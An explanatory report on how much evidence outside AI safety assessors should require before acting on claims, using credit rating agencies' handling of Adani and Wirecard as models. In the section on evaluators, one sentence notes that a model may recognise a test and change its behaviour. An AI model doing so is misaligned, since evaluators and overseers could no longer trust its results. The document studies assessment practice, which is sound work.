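# Evidentiary standards for third-party AI safety assessments: how much proof to require before acting

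## AI safety assessors and the decisions they make

An AI safety assessor is an outside organisation that grades, audits or certifies an AI company's safety practices or systems. Some assessors are nonprofits that publish report cards. Others are research groups that test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and a few have recently begun to work inside the companies. Assessors focus on developers of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Governments, investors, insurers and customers use assessors' conclusions because they cannot inspect the systems themselves.

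Serious claims often reach an assessor before anyone has checked them. For example, a newspaper may link a model to a deadly military strike, a former employee may pass on a document, or a family may sue. The assessor risks raising a false alarm if it acts on a claim that later proves untrue, and missing a harm if it doesn't act on one that later proves true. Its evidentiary standard is the strength of evidence it requires before it takes a given action. How high that standard should be depends a good deal on what information the assessor can see.

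### Outside the company and inside it

Graders rely mostly on public information. For its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, benchmark scores and press reports, plus a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. Much relevant information is not public. For instance, the institute cannot assess how much a company spends on protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

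SaferAI, another nonprofit, examines a narrower range of evidence in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, with results from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere. The paper acknowledges that, because it considers only the written policies, its scores are too low for companies with sound practices but thin documentation and too high for those that don't follow through on strong commitments, and that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without an independent audit. The choice of documents also changes the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a tracker that draws on a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades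 on safety frameworks, so agreement between the two on that subject is weaker evidence than it appears.

Evaluators test the models with whatever access the developer grants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three jobs for them in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): checking the developer's own tests, testing the same safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. In its account, the developer decides when to have an assessment and how deep it goes. Most evaluators' work so far has been testing a model through an external interface before deployment. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model comes too late and covers too little, because a model can do damage inside the company long before release and much of the risk lies in the monitoring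 and procedures around the model. It adds that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies promised deeper, "embedded" assessments. GovAI, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describes these as involving employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged two months earlier.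 The deepest outside access to these companies is therefore only a few weeks old and still depends on their consent.

Full auditing is mostly a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with a check of its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and would interview staff. Current practice reaches at most the first of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels, and only an audit at the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company. Illinois is the first US state to require a form of audit. Under a law its governor signed on July 6, 2026, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety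 Law*). The engrossed text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. However, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

A grader hears claims about every company but can settle few of them. An embedded evaluator may be able to open the log that would settle a claim, but only at one company, within an agreed scope, and perhaps under a duty of confidence. The terms of access matter because an evaluator who confirms a damaging claim but needs the company's permission to publish it can no longer take most of the actions that would make the finding useful. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open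 letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

### What an assessor can do with a claim

The table lists the seven actions an assessor can take, from mildest to most severe. Not every assessor can take all of them. For example, an evaluator that has never published a grade cannot lower one.

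| Action | Who relies on it | Who bears the cost if the claim is untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Log the claim | The assessor's own staff, and anyone who later asks what it knew and when | Hardly anyone |
| Ask the company | The assessor; also the company, which gets a chance to answer | The company's staff, in time; the source, if the question gives them away |
| Open an inquiry | The people who will decide on the grade or opinion | The assessor's budget; the company, if word gets out |
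| Tell a regulator | Officials, and the people they protect | Officials, in wasted hours; the company, which may have to respond |
| Publish a watch notice | Investors, insurers, customers, the press | The company's reputation, and then the assessor's |
| Downgrade | The same readers, and anyone whose contract or policy refers to the grade | The company; customers who left it for no reason; the assessor |
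| Withdraw the assessment | Everyone who needs a current opinion | The company; readers, who now have no opinion at all |

The first three actions are private, and an assessor can drop any of them without a public correction. Telling a regulator is usually private too, but the assessor then no longer controls what happens. The Illinois bill directs the state's emergency management agency to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, and it exempts those reports from freedom-of-information requests. An assessor could use that channel, but officials may choose not to review its report, since the bill requires them to review only those filed by developers.

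A watch notice is a public statement that a grade is under review because of a named event but has not changed. A downgrade lowers the published grade, rating or assurance level. An index with fixed editions is limited in when it can do either. For example, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 grades on June 3, so a claim that surfaced on June 4 had to wait for the next edition or an announcement in between.

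An assessor can withdraw without accusing the company of anything. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold, much as a safety certificate lapses when someone rebuilds the machine. Withdrawal can still harm the company severely. Levi and colleagues put the penalty for failing to have the required Illinois audit at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a developer whose auditor withdrew late in the year could be exposed to that penalty.

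Companies do notice grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, but Mistral also cared enough to complain to Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models like its own. A company knows when it has been the subject of a false alarm, and it has a press office and lawyers to object. When an assessor misses a harm, the people who suffer are users and bystanders, many of whom have never heard of the assessor, and nobody complains on their behalf that there was no warning. An assessor that listens only to complaints will therefore drift towards requiring too much proof before it issues a warning.

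### Four kinds of evidence

The claims that reach an assessor differ in how much checking already lies behind them.

- An allegation is a claim of fact about a company that the assessor has not confirmed. Example: press reports that Anthropic's model Claude may have played a part in the targeting of a school in Minab, Iran, which Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied when the 2026 index went to its graders.
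- A leak is non-public material that someone releases without the company's permission; it may be authentic and still mislead. Example: OpenAI's restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which came out in the press before the company published its whistleblowing policy, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) records.
- Pending litigation is a lawsuit that no court has yet decided. Example: *Raine v. OpenAI*, as it stood in June 2026, in which two parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of their 16-year-old son.
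- A verified finding is a claim that the assessor, or a body it has reason to trust, has confirmed from direct evidence. Example: xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual technical report on a new model), although its own framework promised to share evaluation results.

These labels describe what the assessor knows, and several can apply to one event. When a family sues over a chatbot, the lawsuit's existence is a verified finding because anyone can confirm it at the courthouse, but the family's claims about the chatbot remain allegations.

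A company's own unaudited statements are also unverified, so even a press release fits the literal definition of an allegation. In 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool in an attempt to break into roughly thirty targets. The announcement was unflattering to the product, which is some reason to believe it, but the Future of Life Institute notes that critics said Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check. The institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation. An assessor that demands proof from a company's accusers but not from the company applies a double standard, which favours whichever company publishes the most reassuring documents.

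The Illinois bill would forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because a developer could be fined for breaking this rule, an assessor may fairly give its statements somewhat more weight than a blog post with no legal duty behind it, though they would still be unverified.

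### Whether assessors have a rule for unverified claims

Neither of the two graders' published methods includes an explicit rule for unverified claims. The Future of Life Institute says it applies consistent evidence standards to all companies, but its methodology sets no threshold that an allegation must meet before it counts against a company, and each expert decides how much weight to give it. SaferAI has less need for a rule because it scores only the company's framework, but the drawback is that even a true allegation cannot change the score.

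Guidance for evaluators and auditors concentrates on problems other than how much proof to require. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an intergovernmental group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers how to choose and run automated tests but not how to interpret the results. Brundage and colleagues come closer to the question, calling for fresh reviews after serious incidents and a structured chance for companies to correct factual errors. Their summary of the proposal does not specify how sure an auditor must be that an incident took place before the review begins.

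The Illinois law does set a written standard of proof, though for developers rather than assessors. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish "a reasonable belief" that it occurred. An assessor could write a similar rule for each of its own actions, specifying the action, the strength of evidence required and the deadline.

Credit rating agencies have faced this problem for much longer. The three largest, Moody's, S&P Global Ratings and Fitch, publish letter grades for how likely a company or government is to pay its debts, or a particular bond is to be repaid, in full and on time. In most cases the borrower pays for its own rating, which is an obvious conflict of interest. AI auditing will have the same conflict wherever the developer pays the auditor, as Illinois allows. The agencies often see confidential information, and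 they hear of suspected frauds and lawsuits long before anyone has settled the facts. They also know that a downgrade can itself do damage, because it makes borrowing more expensive for a company already in trouble. Unlike AI assessors, rating agencies can be judged against public, dated events. When a borrower defaults, anyone can look up its rating from a month or a year earlier and see whether the agency acted too late.

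## How credit rating agencies handle unverified information and pending events

Most of what a credit rating agency knows about a borrower comes from the borrower. The rest often comes from people with their own motives for sharing it, such as former employees, prosecutors and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). Under US law and the agencies' own rulebooks, an agency needs fairly little evidence to consider an outside claim, but more to change a rating because of it. Until a claim or event is resolved, the agency can leave the rating as it is and tell investors that it may change.

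### The duties in US law

In July 2010, after inaccurate ratings had contributed to the financial crisis, Congress placed two new duties on rating agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Both are in section 78o-7 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code.

Under subsection (v), an agency producing a rating must consider information that it finds "credible and potentially significant to a rating decision". This covers information the agency already has and information it receives from anyone other than the issuer (the company or government that borrows) or the underwriter (the bank that sells the debt). Suppose an anonymous letter claims that a borrower has invented a tenth of its revenue, and includes details that only an insider would know. The agency may well find the letter credible, and invented revenue would plainly matter to repayment. The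 agency would then have to consider the letter, but it wouldn't have to believe it and could leave the rating unchanged. An equally credible letter about the chief executive's divorce would probably not count as potentially significant.

Subsection (u) requires an agency to refer a third party's tip to law enforcement or a regulator if the tip alleges that an issuer has committed a material violation of law and the agency finds it credible. The duty covers only violations on which no federal or state court has ruled. Congress specified that this duty does not require the agency to verify the information first. This is sensible because the authorities can demand documents and testimony and the agency can't, so an agency that had to prove a fraud before reporting it would report very few.

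The duty to refer is broader than the duty to consider in that it covers alleged violations that have no bearing on the rating. It is also narrower, because it applies only to information received from a third party. If an agency works out for itself that an issuer's accounts look false, subsection (u) doesn't oblige it to tell anyone.

Neither subsection sets a standard for changing a rating. Congress barred the SEC and the states from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC can examine each agency every year to see whether it follows its own procedures, and can take action over ratings that materially breach them. The standard of proof for a downgrade is therefore whatever standard the agency has written into its own procedures.

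A weakness of both duties is that they begin only when the agency itself "finds" information credible. An agency that doesn't want to offend a client can decide that a tip isn't credible, and neither subsection requires it to record why. The SEC doesn't appear to have closed this gap. Its main set of rules under the 2010 law, *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014), covers internal controls, conflicts of interest and many other subjects, but none of the headings deals with tips or outside information.

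Congress requires rating agencies to accompany each published rating with a form that describes the quality of the data used, how reliable or limited the essential data were, and any limits on the agency's access to documents that would have better informed the rating. An agency may therefore publish a rating based on thin evidence, as long as it tells readers so.

### How Fitch gets from information to a published rating

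Fitch describes its procedure in *The Rating Process* (2023). Like an AI safety assessor, it has no legal power to compel disclosure, and it says it would not seek such power over issuers.

Fitch begins its work with what it calls a reasonable investigation. Its analysts use information from sources they believe to be credible, and they reasonably verify the facts they rely on with independent sources, "to the extent such sources are available". Where no independent source exists, Fitch can still use the information. *Rating Definitions* (2024) explains that the depth of the check varies with the country, Fitch's access to management, and whether someone else has already produced an audit report or a legal opinion. It also says that Fitch must rely on the work of auditors and lawyers, and that no amount of checking can ensure that everything it relies on is accurate. If a company has deceived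 its auditor, it will probably deceive the rating agency too, as the German payments company Wirecard did before it collapsed in 2020.

Fitch reviews each monitored rating at least once a year. Analysts must call an earlier review if a development "can reasonably be expected to result in a rating action". This test is stricter than the one in subsection (v), which requires only that information be potentially significant. A credible rumour might deserve an analyst's attention for weeks before it justified an early review.

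A committee decides the rating, so an analyst who has been swayed by an accuser or a finance director can't change it alone. The committee normally has five to nine voting members, at least one from outside the immediate sector or region. The analysts must give it the details of their investigation and a recommendation, and the chair can suspend the meeting if the members need more information. They decide by consensus. A member who can't accept the result must start an internal appeal, which goes to a new committee with at least two new members, typically within two business days.

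Fitch then notifies the issuer at least 24 hours before publication, unless the issuer confirms sooner that it has no comments. It shows the issuer a draft so that the issuer can point out factual errors and confidential information, but Fitch keeps full editorial control. A day gives the issuer enough time to correct a wrong figure but little time to organise a campaign. For urgent decisions prompted by an event, Fitch may publish first and notify the issuer as soon as practical afterwards, although lead analysts based in its EU-registered offices can't use this exception.

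An issuer has no right to appeal a Fitch rating decision. Fitch grants an appeal only if the issuer promptly supplies new or additional information that Fitch considers relevant. If the appeal of an existing rating takes more than two business days, Fitch may tell the market that the rating is under watch. If the appeal changes the outcome, Fitch discloses the change but doesn't publish the original decision.

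When Fitch Ratings no longer has enough information to rate a company, it withdraws the rating and publishes the last grade together with the reason. A company that expects a downgrade could therefore stop cooperating in the hope that its rating is withdrawn before it falls. Fitch says that withdrawals "cannot be used to forestall a rating action", and it tries to update a rating before withdrawing it. It concedes that this is not always possible, for example when the reason for withdrawing is a lack of information, so a company that stops providing information early enough may still be left with a final rating that is too high.

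According to the 2023 document, most of Fitch's ratings do not take into account event risk, such as the risk of fraud or litigation. Fitch rates a company on the available accounts, without marking it down for the chance that they are false, and changes the rating if a fraud comes to light. This approach is defensible, because an analyst has no good way to estimate the chance of a secret fraud at a particular company. But it means that a high rating does not certify a company's honesty, and that a rating will nearly always fall after the bad news rather than before it.

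### Signals for events that are still pending

Because ratings leave most events out, the agencies use two signals to respond to an event that is under way and whose outcome is not yet known. Neither signal changes the rating. An outlook gives the likely direction of a rating over the medium term. A watch or review, the agencies' form of watch notice, means that the rating may change soon.

S&P is unusual in attaching probabilities to its signals of possible rating changes. *Use Of CreditWatch And Outlooks* (2009, republished 2016) calls for placing a rating on CreditWatch, S&P's watch list, when there is at least a one-in-two chance of a change within 90 days. A positive or negative outlook requires at least a one-in-three chance over a longer period. Fitch defines its Rating Watch as a heightened probability of a change, without giving a number. Moody's calls its equivalent a review, which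 overrides any earlier outlook for the company, according to CreditRiskMonitor's *Moody's Rating Terms*.

| Signal | Trigger | Horizon | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch outlook | A trend that has not yet gone far enough to change the rating, or an event whose effects are still largely unclear | One to two years | Fitch changes the rating, revises the outlook or replaces it with a watch |
| S&P outlook | At least a one-in-three chance of a rating change | Generally up to two years for stronger borrowers, one year for weaker ones | S&P changes the rating, revises the outlook or moves the rating to CreditWatch |
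| Moody's outlook | Moody's opinion of the rating's likely direction | Medium term | Moody's changes the rating, revises the outlook or opens a review |
| Fitch Rating Watch | Usually an event, past or expected, whose exact effect on the rating is unknown | Relatively short; Fitch must normally review it and publish a commentary every six months | Fitch raises, lowers or affirms the rating once the effect is clear |
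| S&P CreditWatch | An event or sharp change, with at least a one-in-two chance of a rating change | 90 days | S&P finishes its analysis, normally within 90 days unless the event is still pending |
| Moody's review | A possible rating change that Moody's is actively considering | Near term | Moody's raises, lowers or confirms the rating |

S&P's percentages refer to the chance that the rating will change, not the chance that an allegation is true. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 30% chance that a fraud allegation is true. It puts the chance of a downgrade at 90% if the allegation is true and 10% if it is false, because frightened lenders can hurt even an innocent company. The overall chance of a downgrade is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, which is just enough for a negative outlook but well short of the one-in-two chance needed for CreditWatch. Using the same figures, the agency would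 have to think the allegation as likely to be true as false to reach that threshold.

The choice between an outlook and a watch depends on timing as well as probability. If the trial is two years away, a downgrade in the next 90 days may be unlikely even when the evidence is strong, so an outlook fits better. S&P makes an exception when an event creates enough uncertainty about a borrower. It can then use CreditWatch without working out whether the chance of a downgrade reaches one in two.

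Two other rules guard against using a signal to put off a decision. S&P Global Ratings says it will not delay a rating change it already considers justified in order to give a warning first. When it is certain that a rating must change but unsure by how much, it moves the rating at once to its best current estimate and keeps it on CreditWatch while it works out the size of the change.

None of these deadlines forces an agency to reach a conclusion. Fitch must review the watch and explain it again within six months, but it can then continue the watch. S&P treats 90 days as a norm and generally promises interim updates when a case runs longer. A company can therefore remain publicly on watch for a long time, which does it serious harm if the original claim was false. The rules at least require the agency to keep explaining itself, and a watch notice for an AI company would need a similar rule.

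### The Adani case

The Adani Group is an Indian conglomerate that runs ports, airports, power plants and electricity networks. In less than two years, a short seller and then US prosecutors made serious accusations against it.

In January 2023 the American short seller Hindenburg Research accused the Adani group of manipulating share prices and of accounting fraud, which the group denied. Hindenburg stood to make money if investors believed it. In early February, S&P changed its outlook on Adani Ports and Adani Electricity from stable to negative, while Fitch saw no immediate impact, as Lele reported in *S&P revises Adani Ports, Adani Electricity outlook from stable to negative*. S&P said it was worried that investors' concerns about the group's governance and disclosures might be larger than it had allowed for, and that the group might have trouble raising money. It did not endorse Hindenburg's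 claims. The two agencies responded differently to the same report, but neither had to decide whether Hindenburg was right.

The second accusation came on November 20, 2024. The US Department of Justice issued a criminal indictment and the SEC filed a civil complaint against the group's chairman, Gautam Adani, and others, according to *Adani Energy Solutions Limited* (2024), a note from the Indian rating agency ICRA. Prosecutors alleged a conspiracy to pay about $250 million in bribes to Indian officials for solar power contracts, and said the group had misled investors while raising more than $3 billion in US markets. The group called the accusations baseless. The charges named individuals, not the companies whose debt the agencies rated.

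Bondholders sold without waiting for the agencies, and by November 26 some of Adani Ports' more heavily traded dollar bonds had lost about 8 to 12 cents on the dollar, Deccan Herald reported. That day Fitch put Adani Energy Solutions, Adani Electricity Mumbai and some Adani Ports bonds on Rating Watch Negative, and changed the outlook on four other subsidiaries' bonds to negative. It also put Mumbai's airport and an Australian export terminal on watch, according to Moneylife's *Fitch Puts Adani Group's Infrastructure Entities and Restricted Groups on Negative Rating* (2024). S&P gave three companies negative outlooks, which warn of a possible downgrade.

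Moody's affirmed the ratings of seven Adani entities but changed their outlooks from stable to negative, according to Moneylife's *7 Adani Group Entities' Outlook Changed to Negative by Moody's Ratings* (2024). The charges concerned the chairman and senior managers of one company, Adani Green Energy, but Moody's thought the damage could spread to all seven because Gautam Adani was the controlling shareholder and chaired every rated entity or its parent. Even the project companies with no debt to refinance received negative outlooks, because they could suffer if the legal proceedings exposed weak governance.

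Fitch cited increased governance risk and the danger that the affair would affect other group companies' access to funding, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Fitch puts Adani group entities on rating watch negative*. It planned to monitor whether they could renew their credit lines and obtain new ones, and at what price. Zee Business reported in *Adani Group's corporate governance woes deepen* that Fitch also said a conviction, or signs of weak governance, could put significant pressure on the ratings. Moody's said it could return the outlooks to stable if the legal proceedings ended clearly without material damage to credit, and if the group kept its finances and access to funding in order and strengthened its governance.

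Fitch acted first, in a statement dated March 9, 2025, 103 days after it had announced the watch. It took Adani Energy Solutions and Adani Electricity Mumbai off watch and affirmed both at BBB-, one step above junk. It gave Adani Energy Solutions a negative outlook and said that the US investigations could still put pressure on Adani Electricity Mumbai's rating. Its reason, quoted in The Edge Malaysia's *Fitch removes Adani Energy from rating watch negative* (2025), was that the group had "demonstrated adequate funding access" since the indictment. One piece of evidence was that the Australian terminal had refinanced a loan of A$329 million before it fell due in June, according to Daily Excelsior's *Fitch removes Adani Energy from rating watch negative*.

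The agencies withdrew their remaining warnings over the following ten months. S&P raised its outlook on Adani Ports to positive in August 2025 (FilingReader, *S&P upgrades Adani Ports outlook to positive*, 2025). According to the bond-trading platform BondbloX, S&P's reasons were that the indictment had not noticeably affected the group's funding or its cost, and that the rated companies would not have to pay any fines because the case was against individuals. In November, Fitch returned Adani Ports and Adani Energy Solutions to a stable outlook. The group had drawn more than $24 billion in funding since the indictment, according to IANS's *Fitch Ratings upgrades outlook on Adani Ports and Adani Energy to 'Stable'*. Moody's began to restore stable outlooks on December 8 (IANS, 2025), and did so for Adani Ports on January 15, 2026, according to UNI. On June 26, S&P raised Adani Ports' rating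 from BBB- to BBB, as the company announced in *S&P upgrades APSEZ to "BBB" from "BBB-", outlook Stable* (2026).

The criminal case was still open when the agencies did all this. Moody's had said it "could" return the outlooks to stable if the legal proceedings came to a clear end. It did so without one, although it warned that bad news from the US could still affect the group, according to NDTV. This broke no promise, but an investor who had taken the condition literally would have expected the return to stable to take considerably longer.

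On August 10, 2026, Judge Nicholas Garaufis permanently dismissed the criminal charges at the Justice Department's request, without finding whether the allegations were true, according to The Pioneer's *US court permanently dismisses fraud case against Gautam Adani, nephew Sagar* (2026). The department cited difficulties with evidence and jurisdiction, and said that the alleged conduct was mainly Indian and that no investor losses had been identified. It also suggested that the previous administration had brought the case for political reasons. The judge criticised the department's move as "highly unusual", as Law360 reported in *Judge Lets Feds Drop Adani Fraud Counts But Rebukes DOJ*. In the SEC's civil case, Adani agreed to a judgment with a $6 million penalty without admitting the allegations.

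### What the indictment added as evidence

An indictment is better evidence than a short seller's report in several ways. Prosecutors can compel documents and testimony, and they don't normally profit from a fall in the share price. They also need a grand jury to find probable cause that someone committed a crime. This is a modest check, since the grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and probable cause is far below the standard for a conviction.

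The indictment did not corroborate Hindenburg's 2023 claims. Hindenburg had written about share prices and accounts, while the prosecutors alleged bribery and false statements to investors. Someone who already doubted the management's honesty had reason to doubt it more, but no new support for Hindenburg's specific claims, some of which India's securities regulator rejected in September 2025. An assessor that counts accusations without checking whether they concern the same facts will mistake two separate allegations for corroboration.

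The agencies' signals are a poor guide to how much weight they gave the charges. S&P responded to both the short seller's allegations and the prosecutors' charges with a negative outlook. Fitch saw no immediate impact in 2023 but announced a watch in 2024, so it evidently took the indictment more seriously. However, its published reasons were about governance and funding, and it gave no estimate of whether anyone had paid a bribe. The indictment's existence was verified, and that alone had consequences for credit, because an indictment of a company's chairman can frighten lenders whether or not the chairman is guilty. Within days, the French oil company TotalEnergies announced that it would put no more money into its Adani investments for the time being.

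This also explains how the agencies could withdraw their warnings before the courts had finished. They had asked whether lenders would desert the group, and $24 billion of new funding was good evidence that they would not. Others can check that the loans were refinanced, which matters because the agencies had a commercial reason to be lenient. Fitch, for one, generally charges issuers between $1,000 and $750,000 per issue. The Indian agency Acuité reasoned similarly when it removed its watch on Adani Enterprises' short-term debt. It cited a negligible effect on the company's business and finances, and acknowledged that the matter was still before the courts.

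If the agencies had waited for a verdict, their warnings would have lasted almost 21 months without one being reached. Because no court decided whether the bribery took place, nobody can count the warnings as either justified or false alarms.

An AI safety assessor can copy much of this procedure, but it usually can't close a case in the same way. Lenders mainly care about repayment, and a company accused of bribery may keep repaying its debts. If an AI company is accused of hiding a dangerous test result, the continued support of its customers and investors is no evidence that the model is safe. The assessor has to find out whether the accusation is true or tell its readers that it doesn't know.

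## Late credit downgrades and the case for waiting

Several of the largest American corporate failures look bad for the rating agencies. The energy trader Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, four days after losing its investment grade (a rating of at least Baa3 on Moody's scale or BBB- on the others', which many bond funds require). Moody's took away the telephone company WorldCom's investment grade on May 9, 2002, 73 days before it filed. The investment bank Lehman Brothers never lost its investment grade. All three large agencies still rated it in the single-A range when it filed on September 15, 2008. Academic opinion of the agencies had been mixed until then and became far more critical afterwards, according to Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*

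Famous failures are a biased sample, because people tend to forget the defaults that the agencies saw coming. S&P Global's *This Month In Credit* (2025) reports that 92% of the companies that defaulted in 2024 already had a rating in the CCC category, near the bottom of the scale. This shows that complete surprises are rare, but it doesn't show that warnings come early, since an agency could score well by downgrading a company shortly before it defaulted. Most of these companies' accounts presumably revealed their decline. Fraud is harder to catch because the accounts are false, and someone outside the company usually notices before the agency has any proof.

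### Wirecard

Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after five years of public allegations. The company, based near Munich, processed card payments for merchants. It said that in countries where it had no licence, partner companies handled payments for merchants it had referred to them. Much of the money it earned this way was supposedly held in trust accounts in Asia as security for the partners. Critics alleged that much of this partner business did not exist.

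The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) later investigated how the German authorities had handled the case. Most of the dates below come from its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020).

| Date | Allegations | What others had verified | Moody's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 to February 2017 | The Financial Times, the short seller Zatarra, a whistleblower and a German magazine question the accounts; Zatarra alleges fraud and money laundering | FREP, Germany's accounting review panel, examines the 2014 accounts and finds no sign of error | None; Wirecard has no Moody's rating |
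| January to April 2019 | The Financial Times reports fictitious and backdated contracts in Singapore, and that three partners supplied 95% of operating profit in 2016 | A law firm hired by Wirecard finds small accounting errors; the auditor, EY, approves the 2018 accounts | None |
| August 2019 | The same allegations, still unresolved | Nothing new | Assigns a first rating of Baa3 with a stable outlook |
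| October 2019 | The Financial Times reports inflated sales and profits in Dubai and Ireland | Nothing yet; Wirecard hires the accounting firm KPMG to investigate | Keeps Baa3 and later publishes a comment on the allegations |
| April 28, 2020 | The same | KPMG can neither confirm nor rule out the disputed revenue | Keeps Baa3 |
| June 2 | The same | Wirecard has repeatedly postponed its audited 2019 accounts | Places Baa3 on review for downgrade |
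| June 16 to 19 | The press allegations are now secondary | The banks tell EY that confirmations of €1.9 billion are forgeries; Wirecard discloses a problem on June 18 | Cuts the rating six notches to B3 on June 19 |
| June 22 | | Wirecard says the money probably does not exist | Withdraws the rating |
| June 25 | | Wirecard files for insolvency | None |

Wirecard therefore became insolvent six days after losing its investment-grade rating, about as little warning as Enron's creditors had. But Moody's first rated Wirecard in August 2019, four months after the main claims about the partner companies were published.

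Moody's knew about the allegations against Wirecard. In *Wirecard AG*, an opinion dated June 4, 2020, the agency explained that weak governance and risk control had already held the rating down in August 2019. But it had assumed, relying on the external auditors' opinion, that the problems were isolated events in one region. The authorities also gave it little reason to believe the critics. In February 2019, BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against traders and two journalists for suspected market manipulation.

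Moody's had reassurance from a clean audit, a law firm's findings and an official examination that had found nothing wrong, but all three relied on Wirecard's documents and so could fail for the same reason. Wirecard had hired the law firm, and the auditor and FREP, which ran the examination, both worked largely from what Wirecard gave them. ESMA later concluded that FREP should have looked harder and more sceptically at the allegations that reached it during its examination.

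### What changed between April and June 2020

KPMG investigated the case from October 31, 2019 to April 24, 2020. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) could not establish whether the revenue from the three partners between 2016 and 2018 was real. The partners had not cooperated fully. For about €1 billion of payments into the trust accounts, KPMG had no bank statements, only confirmations from the trustee, who had since ended the relationship with Wirecard and stopped answering its questions. KPMG could trace only €85 million of the partners' payments to accounts at Wirecard's own bank.

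KPMG also reported that Wirecard delivered some documents months late and others not at all, and repeatedly postponed interviews with key staff. Almost everything the company supplied was an electronic copy that KPMG could not authenticate. Some of the contracts arrived on April 22, two days before the investigation ended.

On the day of publication, Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. But KPMG had been unable to verify business that, by Wirecard's own figures, produced most of the group's operating profit. An investor who read only the announcement could easily have taken it for an acquittal. BaFin began investigating Wirecard's statement the next day.

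Moody's put Wirecard's rating on review 35 days after the KPMG report. Its opinion two days later listed weak governance and dependence on opaque partners first among the company's credit challenges, but still described its liquidity as "strong", citing €1.82 billion of cash at the end of September 2019. The €1.9 billion later found to be missing was slightly more than all the cash Moody's had counted as freely available.

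The matter was settled when the banks that supposedly held the accounts answered EY. Two banks in the Philippines said Wirecard was not a client (Chanjaroen, 2020, *That missing $2.1 billion in Wirecard's accounts?*). KPMG had also wanted direct confirmation from the banks' central offices but had not received it by April, which it attributed to the pandemic.

When Moody's (2020) announced the cut to B3, it acknowledged that the issues were still under investigation. It did not wait for a court ruling or for Wirecard to admit that the money was missing. Moody's cited the auditor's lack of sufficient evidence for the cash, signs of fraud in the confirmations, and the possibility that the missing accounts would entitle lenders to demand repayment. The main difference from April was that the banks had now contradicted the company. The lack of proof in April justified doubt about the cash, but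 it took the banks' contradiction to justify treating the money as probably gone.

### How late ratings usually are

Wirecard is a single, dramatic case. To measure whether ratings are generally late, researchers need a benchmark that changes as soon as new information becomes available.

In *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability*, Altman and Rijken (2005) compared S&P's ratings of 1,629 borrowers between 1981 and 2001 with ratings from statistical models. They estimated each company's chance of default from six facts about it, such as its profits, its size and the market value of its shares relative to its debts, then converted the results to S&P's rating scale. S&P's downgrades came about half a year after the models showed the same decline, and its upgrades came about nine months after the models showed the same improvement.

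Part of this delay is deliberate. Agencies aim to rate "through the cycle", ignoring changes in a borrower's condition that they expect to be temporary. They also hold back when they see a lasting change. The simulation that best fitted an agency's behaviour left a rating alone until the borrower's condition had moved by 1.8 notches (steps on the rating scale), then made only about 70% of the necessary cut. An S&P rating had a 5.6% chance of changing in any quarter, but the chance would have been 27% if the agency had kept its long-term view and acted on every change immediately. *How rating agencies achieve rating stability*, published a year earlier by Altman and Rijken, had similarly found that the reluctance to move contributes more to stability than the long-term view does.

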